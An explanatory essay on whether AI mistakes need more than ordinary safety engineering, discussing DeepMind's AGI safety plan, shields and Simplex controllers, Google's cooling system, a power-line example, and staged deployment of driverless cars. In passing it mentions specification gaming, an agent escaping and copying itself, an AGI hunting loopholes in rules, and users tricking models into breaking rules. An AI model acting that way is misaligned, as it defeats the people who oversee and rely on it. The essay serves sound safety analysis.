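# Do AI mistakes need more than ordinary safety engineering?

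## The claim and the argument for it

An AI system can do harm because a user misuses it, because it acts against its developer's wishes, or because it makes a mistake. AI safety researchers separate these cases because they call for different remedies. Some of them think the remedy for mistakes already exists in the methods engineers use to prevent plane crashes and leaks at chemical plants.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give a detailed statement of that view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) sets out their technical plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The AGI they plan for would do at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the dangers into four areas and plan for two of them.

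| Area | What happens | Main driver of the risk | In the plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | No |
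| Structural risks | Harm grows out of dealings among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | No |

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect severe harm from them to be "significantly less likely" than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they think good safety practice can lower the odds further. They still expect the potential damage from mistakes to grow a great deal as AI systems become agents, which act through tools, by running commands or changing records, as well as producing text. Their claim ranks only the causes of severe harm, and they give no probabilities.

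Leaving mistakes out of a research plan requires a further argument. Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to missing capability or missing information, and companies already put enormous effort into making AI more capable, so they think much of the work of reducing mistakes is happening anyway.

### What counts as a mistake

In this scheme, a mistake is harm that comes directly from a short sequence of AI outputs when the system did not know that those outputs would cause harm its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. They also give a present-day example, in which AI systems took sarcastic posts for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

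Severe harm means an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. The threshold is vague, but a single car crash falls well short of it, and so do a ruined pizza and an ordinary power cut. Neither of the two examples of a mistake is an example of severe harm. (In the announcement that went with the plan, Dragan, Shah and colleagues, in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), called the same category "accidents", a word that other writers on the subject also use.)

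Much depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harm lies in the system and its training or in the outside world. A reason inside the system counts as knowledge even if the system cannot put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason. A lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups therefore counts as misaligned, although it does nothing that resembles scheming. A chatbot that jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. A system that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not foresee has also made a mistake. Shah and colleagues compare that case to ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel that freezes any water it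 touches.

This distinction counts much of what people would normally call error as misalignment. Even the advice to put glue on pizza is a borderline case, because a model that recommends glue might well answer correctly if asked whether glue is food, and the probe test may then count it as having "known". The distinction is useful in practice because inspecting a model can in principle settle whether it is misaligned on a given input, whereas judging whether it made a mistake requires examining the setting it works in and the information available to it there.

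The other condition is that the sequence of outputs be short, so that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while the system produces them. DeepMind classes harm that builds up over a longer time as a structural risk, which people in principle have plenty of time to counteract. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for such a category in Lawfare in 2019 because, they said, analysts who look only for misuse and accidents miss it. One of DeepMind's examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities. Shah and colleagues do not specify how many steps or hours count as short. This omission matters for an agent that works for weeks, or for a thousand copies of a model that repeat one bad decision for a month before anybody notices, though hardly for a chatbot that answers one question.

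The claim is plausible partly because it covers only harm that is humanity-sized, quick and unknown to the system that causes it, and few possible accidents meet all three conditions. Neither a million small errors a day nor an accident that killed several hundred people would count against it. The claim would still be false if accidents that met all three conditions could easily happen, and the definition doesn't settle whether they could.

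### What ordinary safety engineering consists of

Safety engineering is the established practice of finding hazards, limiting them by design, testing, adding backups and learning from incidents. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the process. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be, which together give the risk. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public work out what level of risk they will tolerate, and the designers revise the system until its risk falls below that level.

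Designers divide the overall target among the parts, often giving each part a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1. Fly-by-wire flight controls need level 4 because a failure could bring down the aircraft. Level 4 usually means more redundancy (spare components that take over when one breaks), harder testing and tighter limits on operation. In many industries the maker then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the safeguards will work in the conditions the system will meet. Accidents and near misses in service show what the analysis overlooked, and designers use those lessons in the next design.

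Safety engineering can make accidents very rare. The committee cites a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, or about one in nine million. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. But these accidents kill hundreds of people at most, so the figure is evidence about harm far below the severe kind. The method also depends on the system operating in conditions like those its designers considered. Engineers who work with machine learning worry a great deal about distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. The National Academies warn that extending established safety practice to machine-learning components "brings significant challenges".

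Safety engineering also has more than one school, and Shah and colleagues cite the one most critical of traditional practice. They refer to *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who opens by arguing that new technology is stretching traditional safety engineering to its limits.

The traditional approach concentrates on failure. Engineers make parts more reliable, meaning more dependable under the conditions they were built for, and install spares. Leveson objects that a system can be reliable and unsafe at once. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs deployed during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as designed, and a spare computer running the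 same software would also have shut down the engines.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state what the whole system must never do (the lander must not hit the ground with more than a certain force) and then ask what enforces that constraint, which might be a physical interlock, software, an operator, a manager or a regulator. An accident means that some constraint was not adequately enforced. Leveson's later lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), connect the new causes of loss especially with software and autonomy. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies lessons from the same field to the governance of AI.

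AI mistakes resemble the lander accident much more than a snapped cable. DeepMind's imaginary grid agent does its job with incomplete information because it has no channel that would bring it the maintenance records. The agent doesn't break, so an engineer looking for failed parts might find none until the line burned out. An engineer of Leveson's school would ask what was supposed to stop the agent from loading a line beyond its present limit.

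The choice of school affects which safeguards to trust. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly protections. They prefer to remove the hazard, or to loosen the links between parts so that an error cannot spread. One of their examples is a demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

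Dulac and colleagues were arguing partly against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts depend tightly on one another and interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. They find this too pessimistic, because Perrow considered no remedy except redundancy. But they concede that while standard methods lower risk fairly easily where technical knowledge is complete, the difficulty lies in complex systems where it is not. That concession bears on AI because nobody has complete technical knowledge of a large neural network.

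So the citation supports DeepMind's argument if "safety engineering" includes demanding, whole-system methods. It gives much less support to the idea that industry's existing practices are enough.

### Five premises

Shah and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. A mistake involves no adversary.
2. Ordinary practice has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
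3. The same practice should work about as well on AI mistakes.
4. Defences that people build against adversaries also stop errors.
5. Few settings let a handful of innocent actions cause severe harm.

An adversary matters because it searches for weaknesses. Unlike bad weather or bad luck, somebody who wants to black out a city looks for the one weakness that the engineers missed, and keeps looking after they fix it. When nobody is searching, the errors found in testing are a fairer sample of the errors that will occur in use. Volume could undo this advantage, since a system that handles enough cases will meet the rare bad ones by chance. Optimisation could also undo it, because an AI that looks through thousands of plans for the one with the highest score will tend to choose plans whose scores are wrong, much as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues would classify many such cases as specification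 gaming, a form of misalignment in which a system exploits a flaw in the goal its designers wrote down.

The human record is good but less informative than it looks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it partly reflects how high the bar for severe harm is. Most human work, such as surgery or driving a bus, could not significantly harm humanity however badly it went, so the absence of such disasters is little evidence that safety practice prevented them. Only the few activities with that potential, such as handling nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, really test the premise. The premise would be false if those activities had avoided disaster largely by luck.

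Most of the dispute is over whether safeguards against human error also work against AI error. One argument that they do is that an interlock or a relief valve works the same way whoever gives the command. But many safeguards depend on facts about people. Colleagues recognise a tired nurse's slips, people usually work slowly enough for somebody else to step in, and two people seldom make the same slip at the same moment. The inference from people to machines fails if AI errors are stranger than human ones, as the security writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders hold, or if they do their damage before anybody can respond. It also fails if AI systems are prone to correlated failure, meaning failures that coincide more often than independent failures would.

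Time is also a problem. Leveson observes that a basic discovery once took about thirty years to become a product and now takes two or three, which leaves less time to learn from experience. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research until people have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Learning from incidents would then be the hardest part of safety engineering to maintain, but Shah and colleagues don't reconsider their view of mistakes in light of this.

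The premise about defences assumes that measures designed to stop deliberate harm will also stop accidental harm. This is true of measures that limit what anyone can do, such as restricted permissions or isolated networks, but not of measures that act on motives. Shah and colleagues point out that societies prevent deliberate harm partly through the threat of prison, which does not deter honest errors. Their plan against misuse includes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but vetting achieves little when the user and the AI both mean well. The measures they propose against misalignment are the most likely to prevent mistakes too, because those measures treat the AI as an untrusted insider and limit its access whatever its intentions.

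The remaining premise is that extreme-stakes settings, where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm without an adversary, are rare. This premise could support the conclusion almost alone. If errors in nearly every setting are too small to harm humanity, the quality of testing there hardly matters to the claim. Shah and colleagues assert that such settings are rare but do not attempt a count. They would be wrong if these settings were common, or if AI created more of them. For example, if one model ran a large share of the world's power grids, a single bad decision repeated by every copy would still be a short sequence of outputs, but the damage would no longer be local.

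### Four mitigations and two exceptions

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside but still list four things to do about them. One is to make AI more capable, which would help with the pizza example. It would help less in another of their examples, a hospital where staff pass on key information by word of mouth and the AI sees only the digital records. A more capable AI with the same records would still lack that information, unless it was capable enough to ask staff for it.

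They also suggest keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings, by a ban if necessary, which is a political remedy that engineers cannot supply. They cite the U.S. and Chinese leaders' affirmation that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Where AI is used, it can operate behind a shield, a separate check that every action must pass before it takes effect. Their example is an AI system for cooling data centres, which used a shield, among other methods, to stay inside its safe operating envelope, the set of states that engineers know to be safe. How well a shield works depends on how well engineers know which states are safe.

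The remaining mitigation is staged deployment. Developers first release a system where errors do little harm, then widen its use as they find and fix problems, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. This seems to conflict with another part of the plan, where Shah and colleagues describe an "observe and mitigate" strategy in which developers release a technology in widening stages and tighten safety after risks appear. They recommend it for many risks but reject it as insufficient for severe harm, because such harm is too serious to wait for before responding. The two positions are consistent only if the minor errors of the early stages share their causes with the severe errors of the later ones, since staged deployment won't catch a severe error that no minor error preceded.

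Shah and colleagues think severe harm from a mistake is most plausible in two settings. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising it was harmful. Their example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. An AI might have produced them without recognising the danger if scientists had not already warned about it. The second setting is the military, where the stakes are extreme and competition is strong enough to push AI into use despite the risks.

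In each exception, some of the remedies do not work. In research, nobody may know what a shield ought to block. In military competition, staying out is the advice that governments have most reason to ignore. The exceptions matter more than their place at the end of the argument suggests, because a ranking of the causes of severe harm depends almost entirely on the few settings that can produce it. Shah and colleagues do not estimate how likely a disaster is in either setting, so the comparison of mistakes with misuse and misalignment rests on judgement where an estimate is most needed.

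### Support from outside, and an earlier dissent

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts several parts of the DeepMind plan but accepts this one. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), he even widens "ordinary engineering practices" to ordinary practices in general, because he thinks fixing mistakes is what intelligence is for. When no intelligent opponent is in the way, people can apply the AI's intelligence and their own to an error as they would to any other problem.

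That is persuasive for errors that people notice and survive, but less so for an error that causes a disaster the first time it occurs. Mowshowitz also complains that the four areas sort harms by who is at fault, and that they leave out the case in which the AI does exactly what a person wanted and the person was wrong. Elsewhere in the piece, he calls DeepMind's assumption that AI capabilities will not leap suddenly "scary as all hell". He does not connect this with mistakes, but staged deployment depends on the assumption, because if a system's abilities leap between two stages, the earlier tests no longer cover what it can do.

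Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain why anyone would apply good practice, which the DeepMind argument does not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, so market pressure will often be enough, and regulation should fill the gaps. They also list more tools. These include two from system safety: fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They also include the rule of least privilege from computer security, under which a system gets only the access its task requires, and the idea from interface design of making consequential actions reversible.

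They acknowledge three ways this optimism could fail. Competition might be unusually fierce. A company might be so large that it could bring down civilisation before the market punished it; their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. Or an agent might escape and copy itself, which they count as misalignment. They respond to the worry about giant companies by arguing that such concentration of power is the bigger problem and that policy should work against it. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't address one of DeepMind's two exceptions.

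Two other parts of their case weaken as the harm gets larger. They expect countries to be careful because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them, as with nuclear power, but severe harm by definition does not stay local. They also contrast transport, where people can readily trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where attribution is so hard that neither markets nor regulators did much. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, deals mainly with misuse. They still prefer ordinary policymaking there but admit that the United States has not been good at it, so the regulation that was to fill the gaps may not arrive.

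The contrary view predates the DeepMind plan. In *AI Accidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) told American policymakers that accidental AI disasters were an urgent problem alongside deliberate misuse. They describe three kinds of failure. In a failure of robustness, a system's performance collapses when conditions change. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor and control the system while it runs.

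Arnold and Toner agree that many basic principles of reliability engineering apply to AI. Their strongest objection is that modern AI models can't be tested as thoroughly as many older automated systems, which engineers could test exhaustively or analyse mathematically. A modern model has far too many possible situations for that, so its makers check a sample. A sample can show that the system behaves acceptably on average, but it gives no confidence about extreme cases, which include severe harm. They add that conditions such as competitive pressure, operation too fast for human intervention, and the use of one model in many places at once make accidents worse. They also expect old models to stay in service for decades, as programs in the 1960 language COBOL have, so better new models would not fix the systems already running.

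Most of the accidents Arnold and Toner imagine are nonetheless well below the threshold for severe harm. In one, a utility's software drives turbines past their physical limits during a heat wave and triggers blackouts, which is close to DeepMind's own grid example. In another, driverless taxis mistake a singer's face on bus advertisements for a pedestrian and brake, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario that could clearly cause harm on the scale of humanity is a military one, and DeepMind makes an exception for military cases. In it, a missile-defence system mistakes glare on the horizon for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders then order a retaliatory strike. Many of Arnold and Toner's specification failures would also count as misalignment in DeepMind's scheme.

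The two sides are closer on the narrow claim about severe harm than their titles suggest. They differ more over whether the safety engineering that DeepMind relies on is actually in place. Shah and colleagues expect it to contain AI mistakes "as long as we continue to apply" it. Arnold and Toner asked for a shared record of accidents and near misses like aviation's, money for safety research, and common standards with facilities to test against them. All of that is ordinary safety engineering, and in 2021 they found no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a working system for accident risk.

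## A cooling controller whose actions are checked before they take effect

The only working shield that Shah and colleagues cite is part of an AI system that controls cooling in some of Google's data centres. The cooling plant has to remove the servers' heat while using as little energy as possible. Engineers understand such plants well, and the worst likely accident, a hall of overheated servers and an outage in services such as Gmail, falls far short of severe harm. The case is therefore about as favourable to safety engineering as any that involves real machinery.

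Google started in 2016 with a system that only recommended actions, which human operators vetted and carried out. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is Google's own account of the replacement system, which controls the cooling plant directly.

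### One cycle of the controller

Every five minutes the controller goes through the same steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks running in the cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those with low confidence.
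4. From the remainder it picks the actions that should use the least energy, and it vets them against a list of safety constraints that the data centre's operators drew up.
5. The instructions travel to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Monitoring continues after the action. If the AI breaks a constraint anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the fixed rules of conventional automation. A human command always overrides the AI. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, the last of which is constant communication between the cloud system and the plant.

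When the controller first took over, the plant used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than its historical baseline. Nine months later the saving was around 30 percent, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Some of the savings came from methods that surprised the operators. For example, the system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The engineers could safely allow this method without foreseeing it, because they only had to know which plant conditions were acceptable.

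Google gave up some of the savings to make the system safer. The developers limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant could have used, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

This is a company's description of its own product after some months of use. Gamble and Gao say that the system operates safely, but they don't say how often either check rejected an action or how often the plant went back to its old rules. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the checks stopped many bad actions or the AI seldom proposed any.

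### The general mechanism

A shield of this kind has four parts: a set S of safe states, a model f that predicts the next state, a rule for passing actions, and a simple backup controller b that engineers trust. If the plant is in state s and the AI proposes action a, the rule is:

- if f(s, a) lies in S, carry out a;
- otherwise, carry out b(s), the backup's choice.

The rule doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at a, so the shield would work the same way whatever kind of AI Google used. Writers disagree about what kind it was. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to classify it that way without a public primary source.

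S must contain only states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car heading for a cliff edge one metre away at full speed is still on the road, but braking can't save it.

This design long predates the present generation of AI. Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation (2008) traces it to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha's Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify, and a simpler backup that engineers can verify. The Boeing 777, for instance, pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one based on the 747's. Sha's design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*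 (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof, which allows a more powerful backup.

The word "shield" comes from work on computing the checker automatically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay at each setting for at least three seconds. The AI has to learn to run the tank on little energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

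The shield doesn't need that information either, only the flow limits and some arithmetic. If the valve opens at 95 litres and nobody draws any water, three seconds at 2 litres a second will bring the level to 101. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 93 + 6 = 99. To find such rules, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model permits at every step. The shield allows an action only if the system can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does. Even for this small tank, the game has 602 states.

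A shield can sit in front of the AI and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind it and replace an unsafe choice. Google's on-site check is closer to the second arrangement. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields computed by their method always permit at least one action, and that the system can break the safety rule only after the environment has done something the model rules out. The guarantee therefore depends on the model. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres, and the tank would overflow even though the shield had worked as designed.

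That condition is harder to meet in a building than in a tank. DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems, to test a cooling controller at two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent and lists satisfying the constraints among the difficulties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains one source of this difficulty. A controller can be built to guarantee limits on its own actions, but it can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within limits. For example, it can be built never to order a pump below its minimum speed, but it can only forecast whether a room will stay cool enough, which is what people mostly care about.

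### A power line with an out-of-date limit

DeepMind's leading example of a mistake is an agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. This example is a good test for a shield. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts and gets them over two lines, A and B, each with a recorded limit of 100. Suppose also that A is cheaper to use and that the agent can choose how to split the power (in a real grid, physics determines much of the split). Then S is the set of states in which neither line carries more than 100 megawatts, and the backup rule sends 75 down each.

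| Situation | Load on A and B | Recorded limit of A | Real limit of A | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is sound, agent proposes | 110 and 40 | 100 | 100 | The shield blocks the action and the backup sends 75 and 75 |
| A needs maintenance, agent proposes | 90 and 60 | 100 | 70 | The shield passes the action and A burns out |
| A needs maintenance, backup takes over | 75 and 75 | 100 | 70 | A is still overloaded, though by less |

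On the sound line, the shield works as DeepMind hopes, stopping the overload without any information about the agent's reasons. On the worn line, it compares 90 with 100 and lets the action through, because it uses the same records as the agent and has the same gap in its information. Once line A is gone, line B would have to carry all 150 megawatts, 50 over its limit, so it has to disconnect and the town loses power.

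The backup does no better. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that the Simplex architecture handles software failures well, but physical damage can change how the system behaves, so a design made for the undamaged system may not work. A worn power line is this kind of damage. The best-known remedy for mistakes from DeepMind would therefore not prevent DeepMind's first example of a mistake unless somebody also fixed the flow of information.

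Engineers usually guard against such gaps with a margin. If the shield holds each line to 80 percent of its recorded limit, the agent can still supply the town, but an even split of 75 megawatts per line overloads line A. At 70 percent, line A is safe, but the two lines together can carry only 140 megawatts, so part of the town has no power. A margin protects against gaps only up to a certain size, and it reduces usable capacity every day, even when nothing is wrong.

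A temperature sensor on the line would be a better safeguard because its reading doesn't depend on the maintenance records. The same consideration applies to Google's two layers of checking. They are worth more than one layer to the extent that the operators' list and the on-site list come from different information. If both lists copied one faulty rating from the same data sheet, the second check would add nothing. (Using a second AI as the checker raises a similar problem, if both models tend to make the same errors.)

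A blackout in one town is serious but falls far short of severe harm. An error in one record could approach that scale only if that record governed very many power lines, or if the failure spread from grid to grid faster than operators could isolate it.

### Official advice for industrial plants

The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment such as dams and wastewater plants. The advice deals at length with attackers, but it also covers malfunctions that no attacker caused.

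Much of the advice is about building and maintaining a shield. The agencies advise plant operators to set safe operating bounds, decide in advance when poor AI performance will trigger a return to non-AI control, and work out how to bypass the AI if it fails. Operators should test the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live plant. The agencies expect simple predictive models to be used close to the machinery and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to be used mostly in the business offices. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

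The agencies are more cautious than Google was. They advise plants to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Google stopped having operators approve each action because it was too much work. Its operators still supervise the plant and can override the AI, but the AI takes new actions every five minutes, so safety depends mostly on the automatic checks.

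CISA and its partners also warn that the parts of a shield can deteriorate. Changes in a production process can make an AI model less accurate over time, which they call model drift, so the prediction f can become unreliable. Operators who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, which would weaken the human backup. Among other remedies, CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage readings and their own senses. A technician who did that on line A might well have noticed that it was running hot.

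These methods are familiar, which supports DeepMind's view that safety engineering can help with AI mistakes. But the agencies also say that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for such plants, and that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. They add that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. Perrow had the same worry about complex systems. The advice is voluntary, so it shows what specialists recommend but is weaker evidence of what plants do.

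### When nobody can write down the safe set

S is a range of levels for a water tank and a number of megawatts for a power line. An agent told to start a company and make it profitable has no comparable list of safe states. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagree about whether ordinary engineering can cope with such an agent.

Achiam wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety researchers' wholesale rejection of best practices from other engineering fields was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the field should write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for various areas of application.

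Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, counts himself among the people Achiam was criticising. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the Sun's corona. He watched that work but did not do it himself, and he says he isn't really an expert on it.

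As he describes it, high-reliability engineers know exactly what their device should do in every situation they care about, and exactly what conditions it will face. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, including what happens when some of them fail. They take many measurements during tests and compare them with those predictions, because a mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, even when the device would pass a simple pass-or-fail test. They also run full-scale tests under realistic conditions, check the device painstakingly during construction, and work in an organisation that studies its near misses. His colleagues' solar sensor worked the first time in the corona, where they could not try it out beforehand.

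Byrnes then asks how anyone would do this for an AGI that builds a business as Jeff Bezos built Amazon. A sensor's specification can require a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise below a set limit. Nobody could have written such a specification for Bezos in 1994, when the modern cloud-computing business that Amazon later ran did not exist. An AGI in his position would pursue plans nobody has thought of yet, using methods nobody has invented, too fast for people to follow. The lack of a specification is also why the AGI would be so valuable, since a company that could write down every step in advance would have little need for it.

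He still thinks engineers' methods are the only way to get a system to work the first time in a truly new situation, and that an AGI able to act around the world will be in one. So he thinks researchers must find an equivalent, perhaps a specification of the AGI's motives rather than its actions, though he says he doesn't know how. He also directs Achiam's complaint back at OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the capability, culture and time for such rigour, and mostly lack the desire for it too.

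Byrnes argues that a specification can't simply list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He says an AGI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AGI follows the spirit, one line saying "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to engineer reliable obedience to that line either. He also argues that developers can't rely on trial and error even if AI improves gradually, because going from a safe test to millions of AGIs loose in the world is still a huge distribution shift. Similarly, if you fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth.

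Much of this concerns a different danger from the one DeepMind set aside. Byrnes worries about AGIs that might choose to wipe out humanity, and an AGI that searches a list of prohibitions for loopholes is misaligned in DeepMind's scheme. A well-meaning agent wouldn't look for loopholes, so a long list should work better against mistakes than Byrnes's argument implies. But a well-meaning agent can still do something harmful that nobody thought to prohibit, or enter conditions in which nobody has tested it. The bomb example therefore still counts against relying on staged deployment alone.

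Several commenters on the post defended a more modest use of engineering. One argued that developers could make systems extremely dependable at narrow tasks, for example by getting a single response from a language model to resist certain kinds of hack 99.99 percent of the time. The commenter said the case for robust methods never depended on solving every problem of a large agent at once, just as car makers' engineering matters even though it doesn't solve every problem that cars bring to society.

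Byrnes accepts that language models can probably reach 99.99 percent reliability on a specific task in a specific situation, but he distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car, for example, might be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10 percent or 0 percent reliable in cold rain. He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust, and points out that despite years of work, users could still trick every one of them into breaking its rules.

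Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on the job. The cooling controller works on something like the indoor track, and sensors show when it has left. But a narrow task done 10,000 times at 99.99 percent reliability still has about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. That risk is tolerable where a shield or a colleague can catch the error, but not where a single error is a catastrophe. Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, added that after roughly 99.9 percent, each further improvement takes far more money than the last and means giving up far more features and speed. That commenter doubted that a company willing to do this would survive the competition.

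A commenter who drew on Leveson's methods gave a different answer. They argued that engineers don't need to specify everything a system does, only the outcomes they don't want and the states in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, engineers can design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. S works the same way in a shield. This makes the Bezos example much less convincing, because engineers can forbid an agent from operating a chemical plant without knowing its business plan. But somebody has to know that a danger exists before engineers can rule it out, so the approach is weakest against dangers nobody has discovered yet.

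Others would use AI only where S is easy to write. One commenter pointed to systems that prove theorems, or write software inside an isolated computer, which could be very useful even though they can affect very little of the physical world. Anton Troynikov suggested applying reliability engineering to the physical resources that any AGI needs, such as computing hardware and electricity. Engineers could cap what a system consumes, or build a switch, cut off from any network, that shuts down its data centre. Such a switch is far simpler than the AGI, so it is much easier to make dependable. But to stop a mistake, somebody has to notice it in time to use the switch, and the AI can't warn them about harm it doesn't recognise. A cap on electricity works even if nobody notices, but a few wrong actions in an extreme-stakes setting may need very little electricity.

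## Driverless cars and prescribing software released in stages

A shield requires somebody to write down which states are safe, and nobody can do that for everything that happens on a city street. Makers of driverless cars have therefore relied heavily on staged deployment, and DeepMind uses them as its example of the method. Utah is trying something similar with software that prescribes medicines. In both cases, the difficulty is knowing how well success at one stage predicts success at the next.

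### Waymo's record

Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google DeepMind, grew out of a project that Google started in 2009. For years its cars drove with trained staff behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it began public rides on freeways only in November 2025. A year later it was using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

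Each of these steps could expose a different kind of problem. When a staff driver has to grab the wheel, the company learns about a situation the software can't handle, at little risk to anyone. Once the seat is empty, it learns what happens when a car gets stuck and nobody on board can help. A new city brings different road layouts, driving habits and weather. On a slow street, a car whose software can't handle a situation can usually just stop, which does the job of the trusted backup controller in a shield. Stopping in a freeway lane at 65 miles an hour is itself dangerous, so freeway driving removes the car's simplest fallback.

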